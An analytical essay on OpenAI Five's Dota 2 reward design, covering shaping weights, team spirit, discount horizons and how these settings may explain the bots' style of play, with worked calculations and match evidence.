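Berner and colleagues write that they modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but that its guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged does not apply. Some parts of the reward are still close to potential-based shaping. A rise in health or mana adds reward and a fall subtracts it, as a potential requires. Subtracting the enemy's rewards is also compatible with potential-based shaping, because the difference between two teams' potentials is itself a potential.

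Gold fits less well, because a hero keeps the reward for gold after spending or losing it. Suppose a hero gains 300 gold, loses 100 by dying, and then gains another 100. It has received the reward for 400 gold but has only 300. The reward for the extra 100 gold is 0.6, which is less than the penalty for dying. Losing and regaining gold this way therefore lowers the hero's total reward, but that is because of the reward sizes OpenAI chose, not because of the theorem.

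OpenAI had a good reason not to deduct reward when a hero spent gold, since that would have discouraged heroes from buying items. It could have based the potential on net worth, which counts items as well as gold. Buying an item would then have had no effect on the reward, and losing gold would have reduced the reward by as much as gaining it had added. Instead, OpenAI added a small reward for spending, so a hero who gained 2,000 gold and spent it without using the courier received 12 points for gaining it and 1.2 for spending it.

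Another problem is that, because of the time factor, gains and losses don't cancel out as they would with a potential. An advantage worth 1 point at the start of the game is worth 0.6 at ten minutes and 0.36 at 20 minutes. A team that loses it at ten minutes and wins it back at 20 is back where it was but has lost 0.24 points.

The scheme would still break the theorem without the time factor, because it rewards the plain change in health, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where the theorem requires γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The two are easy to compare:

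Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is the safe shaping reward. The rest is an additional payment at every step, and over a game it adds up to

(1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The agent receives this for being in states with a high potential, so it earns some reward just by holding an advantage. For example, a hero might lose half its health and recover it a minute later. With the 180-second horizon that OpenAI used early in training, the agent loses 0.56 in reward and then regains 0.56, which discounting reduces to 0.40. The minute at half health therefore lowers its total discounted reward by 0.16. Under the theorem's formula, that minute would lower the total only if it made the team less likely to win.

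OpenAI Five's teams also kept all the reward they had earned for gold, experience and buildings when the game ended, so delaying a win could increase their total reward. For example, a team that has destroyed both barracks in one lane after 30 minutes might be able to finish the game immediately. If it first destroys the four barracks in the other lanes, it earns 24 points for them and 4 for the mega creeps, a total of about 6 after the time factor is applied. With OpenAI Five's 14-minute horizon at the end of training, a three-minute detour reduces the value of the win by only about 1 point. The detour may be good play, because mega creeps make the win safer, but the agent would have a reason to take it even if it were not.

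There is one piece of direct evidence that OpenAI Five's chance of winning could rise without a matching rise in its reward. While looking into a failed change to the network, a member of the team found that setting a certain group of 128 learned parameters to zero made OpenAI Five win about 55% of games against the unmodified version. Berner and colleagues believe training had not found this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same even though the win rate rose. They could not explain why zero was a special value for these parameters, and we can't tell from this single odd case how often training missed such improvements.

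### How OpenAI chose the weights

Berner and colleagues set the reward weights once, using the team's knowledge of the game, rather than deriving them from data or searching for the best ones. They made minor tweaks when new versions of Dota 2 came out, and found that their first choice of what to reward "worked fairly well". Each experiment was so expensive that they settled many details of the system, including some large ones, without fully testing the alternatives.

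In June 2018, OpenAI said the rewards were based mostly on numbers human players use to judge how they are doing, such as net worth, kills, deaths, assists and last hits. Assists have no weight of their own in the final table, but helping with a kill brings gold and experience, so the agent still received some reward for them.

The weights that Kollortz reproduces from that month are nearly the same as the final ones. Those for gold, experience, health, mana, kills and deaths are identical. The weights of 0.75 for a tier 1 tower and 2 for a barracks cover only the bonuses for destroying them, and each is a third of the later total. Destroying the ancient and winning were worth 10 points in total in both versions. In 2018 OpenAI divided these points into 5 for the ancient's health, 2.5 for its destruction and 2.5 for the win.

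Apart from the reward for a last hit, only the reward for a deny clearly changed, falling from 0.2 to 0.15. A change in the game may explain this. Before version 7.20, players received no gold for denying a creep. Afterwards they received 7 or 8 gold for a melee creep, which is worth 0.04 to 0.05 in OpenAI's scheme. Lowering the weight by 0.05 would have kept the total reward for a deny close to 0.2.

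The final table also has entries missing from Kollortz's selection, including those for the Aegis and the courier. In June 2018, OpenAI Five played a version of the game without Roshan, who drops the Aegis, and with couriers that could not be killed. OpenAI needed these rewards only after it lifted those restrictions.

OpenAI Five could evidently learn to play well despite some mistakes in its reward. The version that beat amateur teams in June 2018 had a bug that gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25, then the highest level in the game. OpenAI found that training went better after it fixed this and several other bugs, but it did not measure the effect of the reward bug separately. Heroes reach level 25 only late in long games, so the bug may have affected few of the decisions the agent was learning to make.

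## Team spirit and the discount horizon

OpenAI hardly changed the reward weights during training, but it changed two other settings as its agents improved. Team spirit (τ) sets how much of its rewards a hero shares with its teammates, and the discount factor (γ) sets how much future rewards count. Raising either makes winning as a team more important relative to collecting gold in the next few seconds.

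Berner and colleagues used different schedules for these settings in two large training runs. The first run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019 and produced OpenAI Five. During this run, OpenAI changed the game version, the neural network and many settings without restarting training. After OpenAI Five beat Team OG, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final code. This took two months and about 20% of the first run's computing resources, and Rerun beat the final version of OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games.

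### How heroes share their rewards

Let ρᵢ be the reward that hero i earns from the events in the previous section, and let ρ̄ be the average for the five heroes on its team. Hero i then receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Each hero keeps all of its own reward at τ = 0 and receives the team's average at τ = 1. OpenAI also subtracts the enemy team's average, which is the same at any τ because sharing doesn't change a team's average.

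For example, suppose one hero gains 250 gold, for a reward of 1.5, and its four teammates earn nothing. The average reward is 0.3. With τ = 0.3, the hero who gained the gold receives 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.14, and each teammate receives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.3. The team's total reward is 1.5 in every case.

| τ | Hero who earned 1.5 | Each teammate | Gain to a teammate that makes up for losing 1 |
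|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0 | No gain is enough |
| 0.3 | 1.14 | 0.09 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |

The last column shows how much a teammate must gain before a hero benefits from giving up 1 point of its own, which is the penalty for dying. Killing a level 10 hero earns about 2.05. If we ignore the lost health, a hero should therefore benefit from dying to give a teammate that kill when τ is 1, but not when it is 0.8.

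Team spirit also affects who takes a kill. When two heroes attack the same enemy, the team's average reward is the same whichever one lands the killing blow. A hero who takes the kill instead of leaving it to a teammate gains 1 − τ times the reward for the kill. This gain is the full reward at τ = 0 and zero at τ = 1, so at τ = 1 the heroes have no reason to compete for the kill unless one of them can make better use of the gold.

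Gershgorn (2018) reports in *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* that the bots behaved roughly as this suggests. They first learned to act selfishly and steal kills from one another. After OpenAI raised team spirit, they started "caring more about team fighting, and saving one another", said Brooke Chan, an engineer at OpenAI.

OpenAI (2019) quotes the commentator Sheever, who played a match on a team of humans and bots, as saying that a bot's hero "gave his life for me". A high τ should encourage such sacrifices, but a single death could have been a mistake. The bots also got better at everything else while team spirit was rising, so we can't tell from anecdotes like this how much of the teamwork came from sharing rewards.

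OpenAI had few other ways to encourage teamwork. In June 2018, it wrote that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel. However, they received almost the same information, including their teammates' health and position, so a hero could respond when a teammate started a fight.

Sharing also changes the balance between kinds of reward. A hero's reward for a tower doesn't depend on τ, but it keeps less of the reward for its own gold as τ rises. A tier 1 tower is therefore worth 375 gold to a hero when τ = 0, about 490 when τ = 0.3, and 1,875 when τ = 1. Raising team spirit shifts each hero's incentives from its own gold toward buildings and winning.

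### Why OpenAI started with a low setting

Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted τ = 1, because a team wins or loses together. But sharing rewards makes credit assignment harder. Suppose a hero lands a last hit, for a net reward of 0.17, while a teammate on the other side of the map dies. With τ = 1, the hero receives 0.03 for the last hit and −0.2 for the death. Training then makes the last hit less likely, even though it was a good move. With τ = 0, the hero receives the full 0.17 and nothing for the death.

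Over many games, the teammates' good and bad luck cancels out, so the hero can still learn that last hits are good, but this takes more games. With τ = 1, a hero's own action has a fifth of its former effect on the hero's reward. If each hero's reward varies randomly by the same amount, independently of the others, averaging over five heroes reduces the random variation only to about 45% of its former size. The hero would then need about five times as much experience to tell a good action from a bad one.

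The same calculation gives an increase of only about 2% for τ = 0.3, 11% for τ = 0.5 and 79% for τ = 0.8. Most of the increase therefore comes as τ approaches 1, and a new agent can share some of its rewards without learning much more slowly. The estimate is rough because heroes who fight side by side earn and lose rewards together, and the value function can predict some of the variation.

A low τ doesn't help with rewards that already go to all five heroes. When a tower falls, a hero at the other end of the map receives 2.25 regardless of what it was doing. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate rewards can backfire in this way.

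### What OpenAI tested

In June 2018, OpenAI said that it raised team spirit from 0 to 1 during training. In the run that produced the final OpenAI Five, team spirit started at 0.3 and finished at 1.0. Rerun also started at 0.3. After 13 days, when Rerun had a TrueSkill rating of 210, OpenAI raised team spirit to 0.8 over a day or two. OpenAI had planned to raise it further to 1.0, but ended the run once Rerun had overtaken OpenAI Five.

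Berner and colleagues also trained smaller agents for about a week each, each with a different constant value of τ, and compared how quickly they reached various TrueSkill ratings. OpenAI's hand-written bot, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, was rated about 105. The agent with τ = 0 learned fastest up to a rating of about 125, but the agent with τ = 0.5 was the fastest to reach 150 and 175.

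This supports starting team spirit low and then raising it, at least for the first part of training. But OpenAI Five eventually passed 250, and the experiment didn't test which setting is best at that level. Berner and colleagues only hypothesise that 1.0 would be best later, because it matches the goal they wanted the heroes to pursue. They also didn't compare a gradual increase with a constant 0.5 over a full-length run.

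Rerun became stronger than OpenAI Five without raising team spirit above 0.8. This doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1.0, because Rerun also used the final versions of the game and the network architecture from the start.

OpenAI briefly tried picking one of four values of τ at random for each game and giving the agent that value as an input. The team hoped that a mix of selfish and selfless games would lead the agent to explore different styles of play. It soon decided that this wasn't helping and went back to a single value. The experiment left behind 128 unused parameters, and OpenAI Five later played better without them.

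### The Divine Rapier problem

Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its holder dies, so an enemy or a teammate can pick it up. OpenAI added it to OpenAI Five's training on 28 November 2018, five months into the run. When OpenAI trained Rerun, it tried to include all the final items from the beginning. As the heroes began to use the Rapier, their reward and TrueSkill rating fell. When OpenAI repeated the experiment without Rapiers in the shop, the rating kept rising.

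Berner and colleagues suggest that the first run avoided this because team spirit had already reached 1 when they added the Rapier. They reason that passing such a valuable item between heroes may make rewards vary more, which would prevent the agent from learning a reliable value function.

OpenAI doesn't explain how τ = 1 would help, but the formula suggests one way. If a hero dies and a teammate picks up its Rapier, the first hero will probably earn less from then on and the teammate more. With τ = 1, both receive the team's average, so it matters much less which of them has the item. If an enemy picks it up, however, the whole team is worse off at any τ. Full sharing would therefore remove only part of the extra variation.

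Another possible explanation is that OpenAI Five was already strong enough by late November to cope with the Rapier even at a lower τ. Berner and colleagues don't report a test that separates the effect of team spirit from that of skill. The episode does show that the order in which they added things mattered, although they had seen no reason beforehand to expect it.

### From discount factor to game time

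OpenAI Five makes a decision every 0.133 seconds of game time. Berner and colleagues use this to convert the discount factor into a horizon in seconds:

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is 0.133 seconds. A reward that is one horizon away counts for about 37% of its full size. In June 2018, OpenAI described the same thing with a half-life, which is the delay after which a reward counts for half. The half-life is about 0.69 times the horizon.

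With γ = 0.998, for example, the horizon is 0.133 / 0.002 = 67 seconds and the half-life is 46 seconds. In the training run it described in June 2018, OpenAI started with this value and raised it to 0.9997, which gives a horizon of 444 seconds and a half-life of about five minutes. A change of less than 0.002 in γ made the horizon more than six times as long.

These were long horizons for the time. OpenAI Five learned with the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm, and OpenAI says the longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO was half a second. OpenAI gives half-lives of 4.4 seconds for *Rainbow* and 46 seconds for *Observe and Look Further*, two papers on learning to play Atari games.

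OpenAI and many other researchers had expected such long delays to require new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets goals and another carries them out. OpenAI concluded that existing algorithms could handle long horizons given enough computing power and a reasonable way of exploring. But the intermediate rewards also helped by shortening many of the delays.

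### What a distant win is worth

In the final OpenAI Five run, the horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds. Rerun started at 180 seconds, and OpenAI began raising this to 360 after 20 days. The table shows the discounted value, at these horizons, of the reward of 5 for winning when the win is ten minutes away. The last column gives the amount of gold a hero would have to gain 30 minutes into the game to earn the same reward immediately, if it kept the whole reward.

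| Horizon | γ | Half-life | Value of the win | Equivalent in gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | 42 seconds | 0.0002 | Less than 1 |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 2.1 minutes | 0.18 | About 140 |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 4.2 minutes | 0.94 | About 730 |
| 840 seconds | 0.9998 | 9.7 minutes | 2.4 | About 1,900 |

With a 60-second horizon, a win ten minutes away counts for less than a single piece of gold. Until a hero is close to winning, the intermediate rewards therefore determine almost everything it learns, and those for towers and barracks have to lead it to the enemy base. A win one minute away counts for 1.8, which is enough to make the hero finish the game.

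With an 840-second horizon, the reward for winning keeps almost half its value and outweighs most rewards a hero could earn for itself in the meantime. Team spirit widens the gap, because a hero with τ = 1 receives only a fifth of the reward for the gold it gains. The hero would then have to gain about 9,400 gold to match the discounted reward for winning.

Even with the longest horizon, the intermediate rewards outweigh the win at the beginning of the game. When the win is 45 minutes away, an 840-second horizon reduces its value from 5 to 0.2, equal to the reward for 33 gold at that stage. With Rerun's 360-second horizon, the win is worth less than 1 gold. Rerun therefore had to learn how to open a long game almost entirely from the intermediate rewards. For a later run that rewarded only winning, OpenAI used a horizon of one hour.

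The time factor from the previous section shrinks every reward except the one for the result, which also shortens the horizon for those rewards. With a discount horizon of 840 seconds, the combined horizon for gold, kills and buildings is about eight minutes, while the win keeps the full 14. With a discount horizon of 60 seconds, the time factor shortens the horizon for gold, kills and buildings by only about three seconds.

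### Learning about events minutes away

A longer horizon can make an action's effect harder to detect. Suppose a hero uses an ability whose full effect is clear within a few seconds. With a horizon of 840 seconds, the hero's total reward also includes many minutes of later fights that had nothing to do with the ability. If these later rewards vary independently from step to step, making the horizon 14 times as long makes their random variation about 3.7 times as large. In the worst case, the agent would need 14 times as much experience to detect the ability's effect.

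The value function reduces this problem. After every decision, the training program compares the value function's old estimate with the reward that arrived plus the new estimate. If the sum is higher than the old estimate, the program gives credit to the actions just before it. It multiplies this credit by roughly 0.95 for each decision in between, so an action 20 decisions earlier (less than three seconds) receives about 36% of the credit, and an action 100 decisions earlier receives less than 1%.

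OpenAI Five therefore can't learn directly from a win that comes ten minutes after a good move, so the value function has to learn that the move led to a better position. For example, a team that kills Roshan and takes the Aegis usually earns higher rewards later. Once the value function can predict this, its estimate rises as soon as the team has the Aegis, and the heroes receive credit for the fight that won it.

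The program also learned from games before they finished. The machines running the games sent back data every 256 decisions, or about 34 seconds of play. In an early version they sent whole games, but by the time a game finished, the agent had changed so much that learning from it was often useless or harmful. With the shorter pieces, the value function had to estimate the rewards that would come after each piece ended.

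An untrained value function can't predict the next minute, let alone the next 14, which is a good reason to start with a short horizon. Berner and colleagues expected to find long-term planning only in highly skilled agents. They lengthened OpenAI Five's horizon when progress levelled off, and they don't claim that their settings were optimal.

### Evidence of long-term planning

In June 2018, OpenAI cited the way its heroes gathered to attack towers as evidence that they were planning ahead. The professional commentator Blitz judged them only about average at last hits, but they prioritised objectives as professional teams often do, giving up short-term gold for control of the map.

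This is fairly weak evidence for a long horizon, because destroying a tower earns a reward too. At 500 gold a minute, a hero would need 45 seconds to earn as much reward from gold as it gets for a tier 1 tower. If a team can destroy the tower faster than that, attacking it can earn more than collecting gold even when the agent looks only a minute or two ahead.

OpenAI developer Jonathan Raiman said in a Reddit question-and-answer session in April 2019 that planning was hard to separate from other aspects of play, but that the heroes seemed to commit to particular towers and other objectives 60 to 90 seconds in advance. OpenAI had found this by training small networks to predict, from a hero's internal state, which enemy buildings the hero would soon help to destroy.

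The heroes may have planned further ahead than 90 seconds, but these predictions would have missed most longer plans. Berner and colleagues trained the predictions with a discount horizon of two minutes, so a building that a hero was certain to attack six minutes later would score only about 5%.

In the same session, another developer said the team had been surprised by how easily OpenAI Five learned to move heroes between lanes early in the game. The team had expected this to be hard because a hero loses reward as soon as it leaves its lane. A successful attack in another lane could bring a reward within a minute, but an agent that looked only a few seconds ahead would have little reason to move.

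### Longer horizons for a trained agent

Berner and colleagues tested the horizon more directly by taking an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continuing its training with different horizons. They measured how often each new version beat the original agent. They also continued training at 180 seconds to separate the benefit of a longer horizon from the benefit of more training.

The versions with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest the researchers tried, 6 to 12 minutes, but the gains shrank as the horizon grew. Berner and colleagues conclude that their training method could assign credit correctly over these periods, and that the agent could learn to earn rewards that far ahead.

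Longer horizons helped a skilled agent win, but part of the improvement may have a simpler explanation. A longer horizon also makes the win count for more relative to gold and kills. A win five minutes away has a discounted value of 0.94 with a horizon of 180 seconds and 3.3 with a horizon of 720 seconds. The agent might therefore have won more often because it stopped delaying the end of the game to collect other rewards, without getting better at long-term planning. We can't tell from the win rates alone whether better planning or the greater weight on winning mattered more.

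Rerun overtook OpenAI Five with a horizon of 360 seconds, less than half of OpenAI Five's final 840. Berner and colleagues list the increase from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that turned out not to be important, but they also give Rerun's shorter horizon as one reason to think it would have kept improving. These can both be true if the last increase helps a little but isn't necessary. That would fit the shrinking gains in their experiment, but OpenAI stopped training Rerun before trying the longer horizon.

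## What the shaped reward did to OpenAI Five's play

Berner and colleagues write that the shaped reward probably influenced OpenAI Five's style of play, but that this style is hard to analyse rigorously. Apart from their tests of team spirit and the horizon, they report only two experiments that changed what the heroes were rewarded for. One removed every reward except the one for winning or losing, and the other removed the penalty for being in the wrong lane. Most of the other evidence comes from people watching OpenAI Five's games, where the effects of the reward are hard to separate from those of the horizon, the scripts and self-play.

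### Training five heroes on wins and losses alone

The team trained only on wins and losses reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, about 100 points below the version that beat Team OG. It was about 50 points above OpenAI's hand-written bot, enough to win practically every game against it. Berner and colleagues were surprised that the team learned so much. But it needed far more games than a team trained with the shaped reward, and the same was true of the win-only bot in one-against-one Dota 2.

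The 100-point gap overstates what the shaped reward contributed, because OpenAI ran this experiment on a small scale. In its other small experiments, which used an eighth of Rerun's batch size and lasted about a week, the standard team with the shaped reward reached a rating of 175, high enough to beat the win-only team in about 98% of games.

OpenAI also lengthened the horizon for this run from 180 seconds to one hour. It had little choice, because with the shorter horizon a win 45 minutes away would count for less than a millionth of its full value, compared with 47% with the longer one. But a longer horizon can also slow learning, and OpenAI did not train a team with both the shaped reward and a one-hour horizon, so we can't tell how much of the slowdown came from removing the intermediate rewards.

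The heroes rewarded only for winning also shared their rewards fully. Winning earns every hero on the team the same reward, so team spirit makes no difference when there are no other rewards. In OpenAI's standard small experiments, by contrast, team spirit was 0.3, so each hero kept most of the reward for its own gold and kills.

Berner and colleagues watched some of the win-only team's games and found that the team seemed to play the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. The training method probably explains this. OpenAI trained on 34-second pieces of games, and only the last of the roughly 80 pieces in a 45-minute game includes the result. The value function has to learn which positions near the end are winning before it can learn which earlier positions lead to them, so it learns the opening last. The shaped reward gives the agent something to learn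 from in the first minute.

The late fights suggest that heroes can learn to fight as a team without a reward for kills. Full reward sharing may have helped, but OpenAI did not measure coordination in either team.

### Five heroes in one lane

OpenAI added the lane penalty to break up the group of five that its other rewards had encouraged. Berner and colleagues call this grouping a large local minimum, meaning that small changes to the strategy made it worse even though a very different strategy would have been better. For example, a hero who left the group to collect gold in another lane would give up its share of the rewards from the next fight and might meet five enemies alone.

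But when Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without the random lane assignments, they found little difference in TrueSkill and concluded that the assignments may not have been necessary.

A few explanations could reconcile this with what the designers had seen. Other changes to the training program may have solved the problem by then, or more training may have let the agents unlearn the habit. The agents without lane assignments may also have kept grouping up without becoming much weaker, since TrueSkill measures how often a team wins, not where its heroes stand.

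Grouping up is often good play later in the game. In June 2018, OpenAI listed five-hero attacks among the high-level strategies its agents learned with further training. The designers wanted to stop the heroes from grouping up too early, and a penalty that ended at a random time was a fairly crude way to do that.

### A better team with the same reward

When OpenAI set 128 of OpenAI Five's parameters to zero, the team won more games but earned about the same shaped reward, a more direct sign of a gap between the reward and winning. We can estimate its size. A win earns each hero 5 points and a loss subtracts 5, so raising the win rate from 50% to 55% adds an average of 0.5 points per hero for the result. For the total to stay the same, each hero would have to lose 0.5 points elsewhere, which is the reward for about 390 gold at 30 minutes.

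The original team was evidently collecting a little more of something that did not help it win, but Berner and colleagues do not say what. They describe the shaped reward only as "approximately the same", so it may have risen too little to guide training.

Training could have produced the better version by adjusting other parameters in the next layer, because the 128 parameters did not depend on what was happening in the game. But that version was hard to find. When the team changed the 128 parameters in random directions, OpenAI Five always got worse.

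The improvement was small, however. A 55% win rate corresponds to a little over one TrueSkill point, and OpenAI's small training runs differed by about two points even with identical settings.

### Winning despite a bug

OpenAI Five beat amateur teams despite the bug that penalised heroes for reaching level 25, but this is only weak evidence that the details of the reward don't matter much.

OpenAI Five's four games at an internal event on 6 June lasted 15 to 32 minutes, usually too short for any hero to reach level 25. Both teams in self-play also had the same bug, so it gave neither an advantage. It may even have encouraged fast wins, because a team that won early avoided the penalty. A mistake in the reward for gold or towers would have affected every game from the first few minutes, and OpenAI Five might not have coped nearly as well.

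### Early fights and fast wins

According to Berner and colleagues, early in training OpenAI Five tended to fight in large groups rather than collect resources for later. It could win in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage. If its opponents avoided the early fights, it fell far behind with no way to recover, and often lost after more than 45 minutes.

The lengths of its matches against strong human teams in August 2018 roughly fit this description:

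| Date | Opponent | Wins (minutes) | Losses (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 21:38, 24:56 | 35:47 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 17:00 | 48:46, 38:55 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | None | 52:29, 45:44 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 48:57, 48:16, 31:33 | None |

The loss in the 35-minute game is weak evidence about OpenAI Five's style. The audience deliberately picked a bad set of heroes for OpenAI Five, which estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began (OpenAI, 2018). By October, OpenAI Five could also win long games.

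The players who faced OpenAI Five on 5 August noticed how quickly it attacked. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, Fogged says human teams stop to ask whether they are stronger, while the bots "would just instantly start attacking". Merlini was surprised that they attacked him near his own tower as the first wave of creeps arrived.

The reward could explain much of this. Kills and towers earn rewards immediately, and the time factor makes them worth more early in the game. OpenAI Five's horizon was also only 60 seconds when training began, so the agent had little reason to save gold for a fight 20 minutes later. Self-play may have reinforced the habit, because an agent whose opponents always sought fights would rarely learn how to play against a team that avoided them.

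OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) gives another explanation for OpenAI Five's "high-pressure playstyle". Until shortly before The International in August 2018, every hero had its own courier, which enemies could not kill. These couriers constantly delivered healing items, so OpenAI Five's heroes could keep attacking when low health would normally have forced them to stop and recover.

OpenAI switched to a single courier that enemies could kill, and trained with it for only six days before the tournament. The AI researcher Mike Cook, who commented live on the match against paiN Gaming, thought the change had made OpenAI Five less aggressive. He also noticed that it went for Roshan twice, sacrificing part of its base to do so.

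However, OpenAI Five kept this style after the change. It had a single courier again when it played Team OG in April 2019, and it made its first kill within ten seconds, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019). Extra healing probably made constant attacks easier to learn, but the final agent did not need it to play that way.

### Lowering the rewards overnight

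After OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming, its team lowered the intermediate rewards, such as those for gold and kills, hoping the agent would concentrate more on winning, engineer Filip Wolski explained in The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018). OpenAI Five also lost the second match.

The Register found OpenAI Five less jittery and more aggressive in the second match. The heroes chased enemies as a group and headed for the towers within two minutes. A smaller reward for gold may have led OpenAI Five to give gold less priority, but it also faced a different opponent and played a different set of heroes. It had trained with the new reward for less than a day, which may not have changed its behaviour much.

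This change was larger than the "minor tweaks" to the reward that Berner and colleagues describe. They acknowledge that the team frantically changed other settings in the days before the tournament, and concluded that human intuition under time pressure was a poor way to choose them. OpenAI evidently did not keep the lower rewards, because the final weights are nearly the same as those from June 2018.

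### Who gets the gold

Human teams usually give most of their gold to one or two heroes, who become very strong with expensive items, and less to the others, called supports. In June 2018, OpenAI Five gave its supports a lot of gold and experience early. OpenAI says this made the team's damage peak sooner and helped it win fast.

Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five later moved closer to human practice and began to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes. But it still spread its gold more evenly than Team OG. At the end of their first game, OpenAI Five's richest hero was just over 7,000 gold ahead of its poorest in net worth, while the gap on OG's team was more than 18,000, according to the esports site The Game Haus.

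The reward may have contributed to this. A hero earns 0.006 points per unit of gold whether it is a support or the team's main fighter. The agent would have to learn the advantage of giving gold to a particular hero from the rewards that hero earned many minutes later with better items. A 60-second horizon makes learning this nearly impossible, but the 840-second horizon at the end of training gives the agent a much better chance.

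The Game Haus also observed that OpenAI Five's supports killed enemies as quickly as they could instead of leaving the kill to a richer teammate. Full team spirit would explain this, but the more even distribution of gold may also have resulted from winning fights, which brings gold to supports too.

A Reddit user who watched the match against paiN Gaming complained that OpenAI Five gave the Aegis to supports, who contributed less to fights than the main damage dealers. In the final list of rewards, gaining the Aegis earns all five heroes 5 points regardless of who holds it. If the reward was the same when the match was played in August, it did not directly encourage the team to give the Aegis to a damage dealer rather than a support.

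### Average at last hits

OpenAI Five was average at last-hitting in June 2018, which is harder to explain because OpenAI's one-against-one bot had been excellent at it. The heroes may have given up last hits to attack towers, but the result would look the same if the team had not learned to time its attacks well.

The reward could explain the weakness if the weight for a last hit was already negative, because heroes then had little to gain from landing last hits themselves. This explanation is much less plausible if the weight was positive, as in Kollortz's report.

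The two bots also played very different games. One-against-one matches are short, and the players spend most of them competing for creeps. Five-hero teams have many other ways to gain an advantage, and OpenAI Five had to learn them all at once.

### Spending instead of saving

Berner and colleagues noticed that the final OpenAI Five used up items and used powerful, slow-recharging abilities more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity.

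The reward and the scripts provide a good explanation for how OpenAI Five used healing items. For most of the game, a script bought a replacement when a hero used one, and the hero kept the reward it had received for the gold. Restoring health also earned an immediate reward. The drawback came later, because gold spent on healing could not buy an item that would make the hero stronger.

The shaped reward explains less about how the agent used its abilities than the horizon does. Using an ability costs mana, which lowers the reward a little, but there is no penalty for the wait before it can be used again. With a horizon of 60 seconds, a fight two minutes away counts for only 14% of its full value, so an agent has little reason to save an ability for it. With a horizon of 840 seconds, the fight counts for 87%. The final agent still used its abilities freely, which may have been good play,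 since a player who always waits for the perfect moment uses an ability fewer times in a game.

OpenAI Five plainly misused some spells. As it came under pressure from paiN Gaming, Cook saw one hero cast her most important spell with no enemies nearby, and another use a disabling spell on a single small monster. In The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, an interview after the tournament, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman argued that people make too much of such behaviour. A semi-professional player had once blamed the one-against-one bot's repeated losses on its strange habits. A week later the bot beat him, with the same habits. Brockman concluded that the habits did not matter, because training would have removed them if they had.

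That argument is reasonable for habits that lose many games, but the 128 parameters are a counterexample for habits that lose only a few. In that case, training left the agent with a weakness that OpenAI could fix by hand. If a habit earns enough intermediate reward to make up for a few lost games, training may keep it indefinitely.

A player whose hero has died can pay gold to bring it back immediately, and human players often save gold to do this late in the game. Against Team OG, OpenAI Five bought heroes back early. It had learned to make this decision itself, after OpenAI replaced the buyback script in December 2018. According to Player.One, Brockman was not surprised, since the bots generally favoured short-term gains. He said that people in test games had laughed at the buybacks and then lost.

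The reward does little to discourage an early buyback, because the hero keeps the points it earned for the gold it spends and can start earning more as soon as it returns. But returning early can also save a tower or win the next fight, so the reward could have encouraged buybacks that helped the team win.

The reward also penalized death less when a hero was already badly hurt. In the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's Crystal Maiden was surrounded with less than a tenth of her health left, and used her strongest ability instead of trying to escape. According to The Game Haus, this led to a fight in which OpenAI Five killed three heroes and lost one. A hero who dies at 10% health loses 1.44 points, rather than the 3 lost from full health, because it has already lost most of the reward for its health. Killing a level 10 hero earns about 2.05. The reward therefore favoured the risk, as most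 human players would if they could judge it as precisely.

### Habits that came from elsewhere

Some of OpenAI Five's oddest behaviour has explanations other than the reward. It often placed wards, items that reveal part of the map, in useless spots. OpenAI found that the network used the same output to choose where to move and where to place a ward, so heroes often seemed to drop wards in the direction they were walking. OpenAI split the output in two before the match on 5 August. A script also decided when to buy wards, as an OpenAI developer posting as nadipity explained on Reddit in 2019. The reward may still have played a part, since it includes nothing for seeing more of the map, and WIN.gg still reported many wards in questionable places at The International.

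WIN.gg also thought that the bots spent too much time in Roshan's pit. The large reward for the Aegis could explain this, but so could the training games, in which OpenAI randomized Roshan's health so that heroes would learn to fight him. A visit to the pit was therefore sometimes much more rewarding in training than in a normal game.

Good strategy could also develop without a specific reward. In June 2018, OpenAI Five repeatedly gave up its own safest lane to control the enemy's safest lane. Professional teams had adopted this strategy only in the previous few years, and Blitz said he had learned it after eight years of play. A tower earns the same reward in every lane, so OpenAI Five must have learned from self-play that the exchange was worth it. Irpan was not very surprised by the teamwork that Blitz admired, given how much each hero could see of its teammates.

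### From losing in August to beating the champions

OpenAI attributes the improvement between August 2018 and April 2019 to eight times as much training computation. The April system won 99.9% of games against the August one, with the advantage of playing on the version of Dota 2 it had trained on. OpenAI made many other changes, including doubling the size of the network's memory layer just after the tournament. The reward weights stayed almost the same, so the August losses don't show that this reward led to a style that could not beat professionals.

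Team OG used a line-up meant to exploit OpenAI Five's supposed weakness against early ambushes and its difficulty with unpredictable play, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. The plan worked for a while, and OG led the first game by 19 kills to 16 after 18 minutes. Their captain, N0tail, later said he had thought they would win it.

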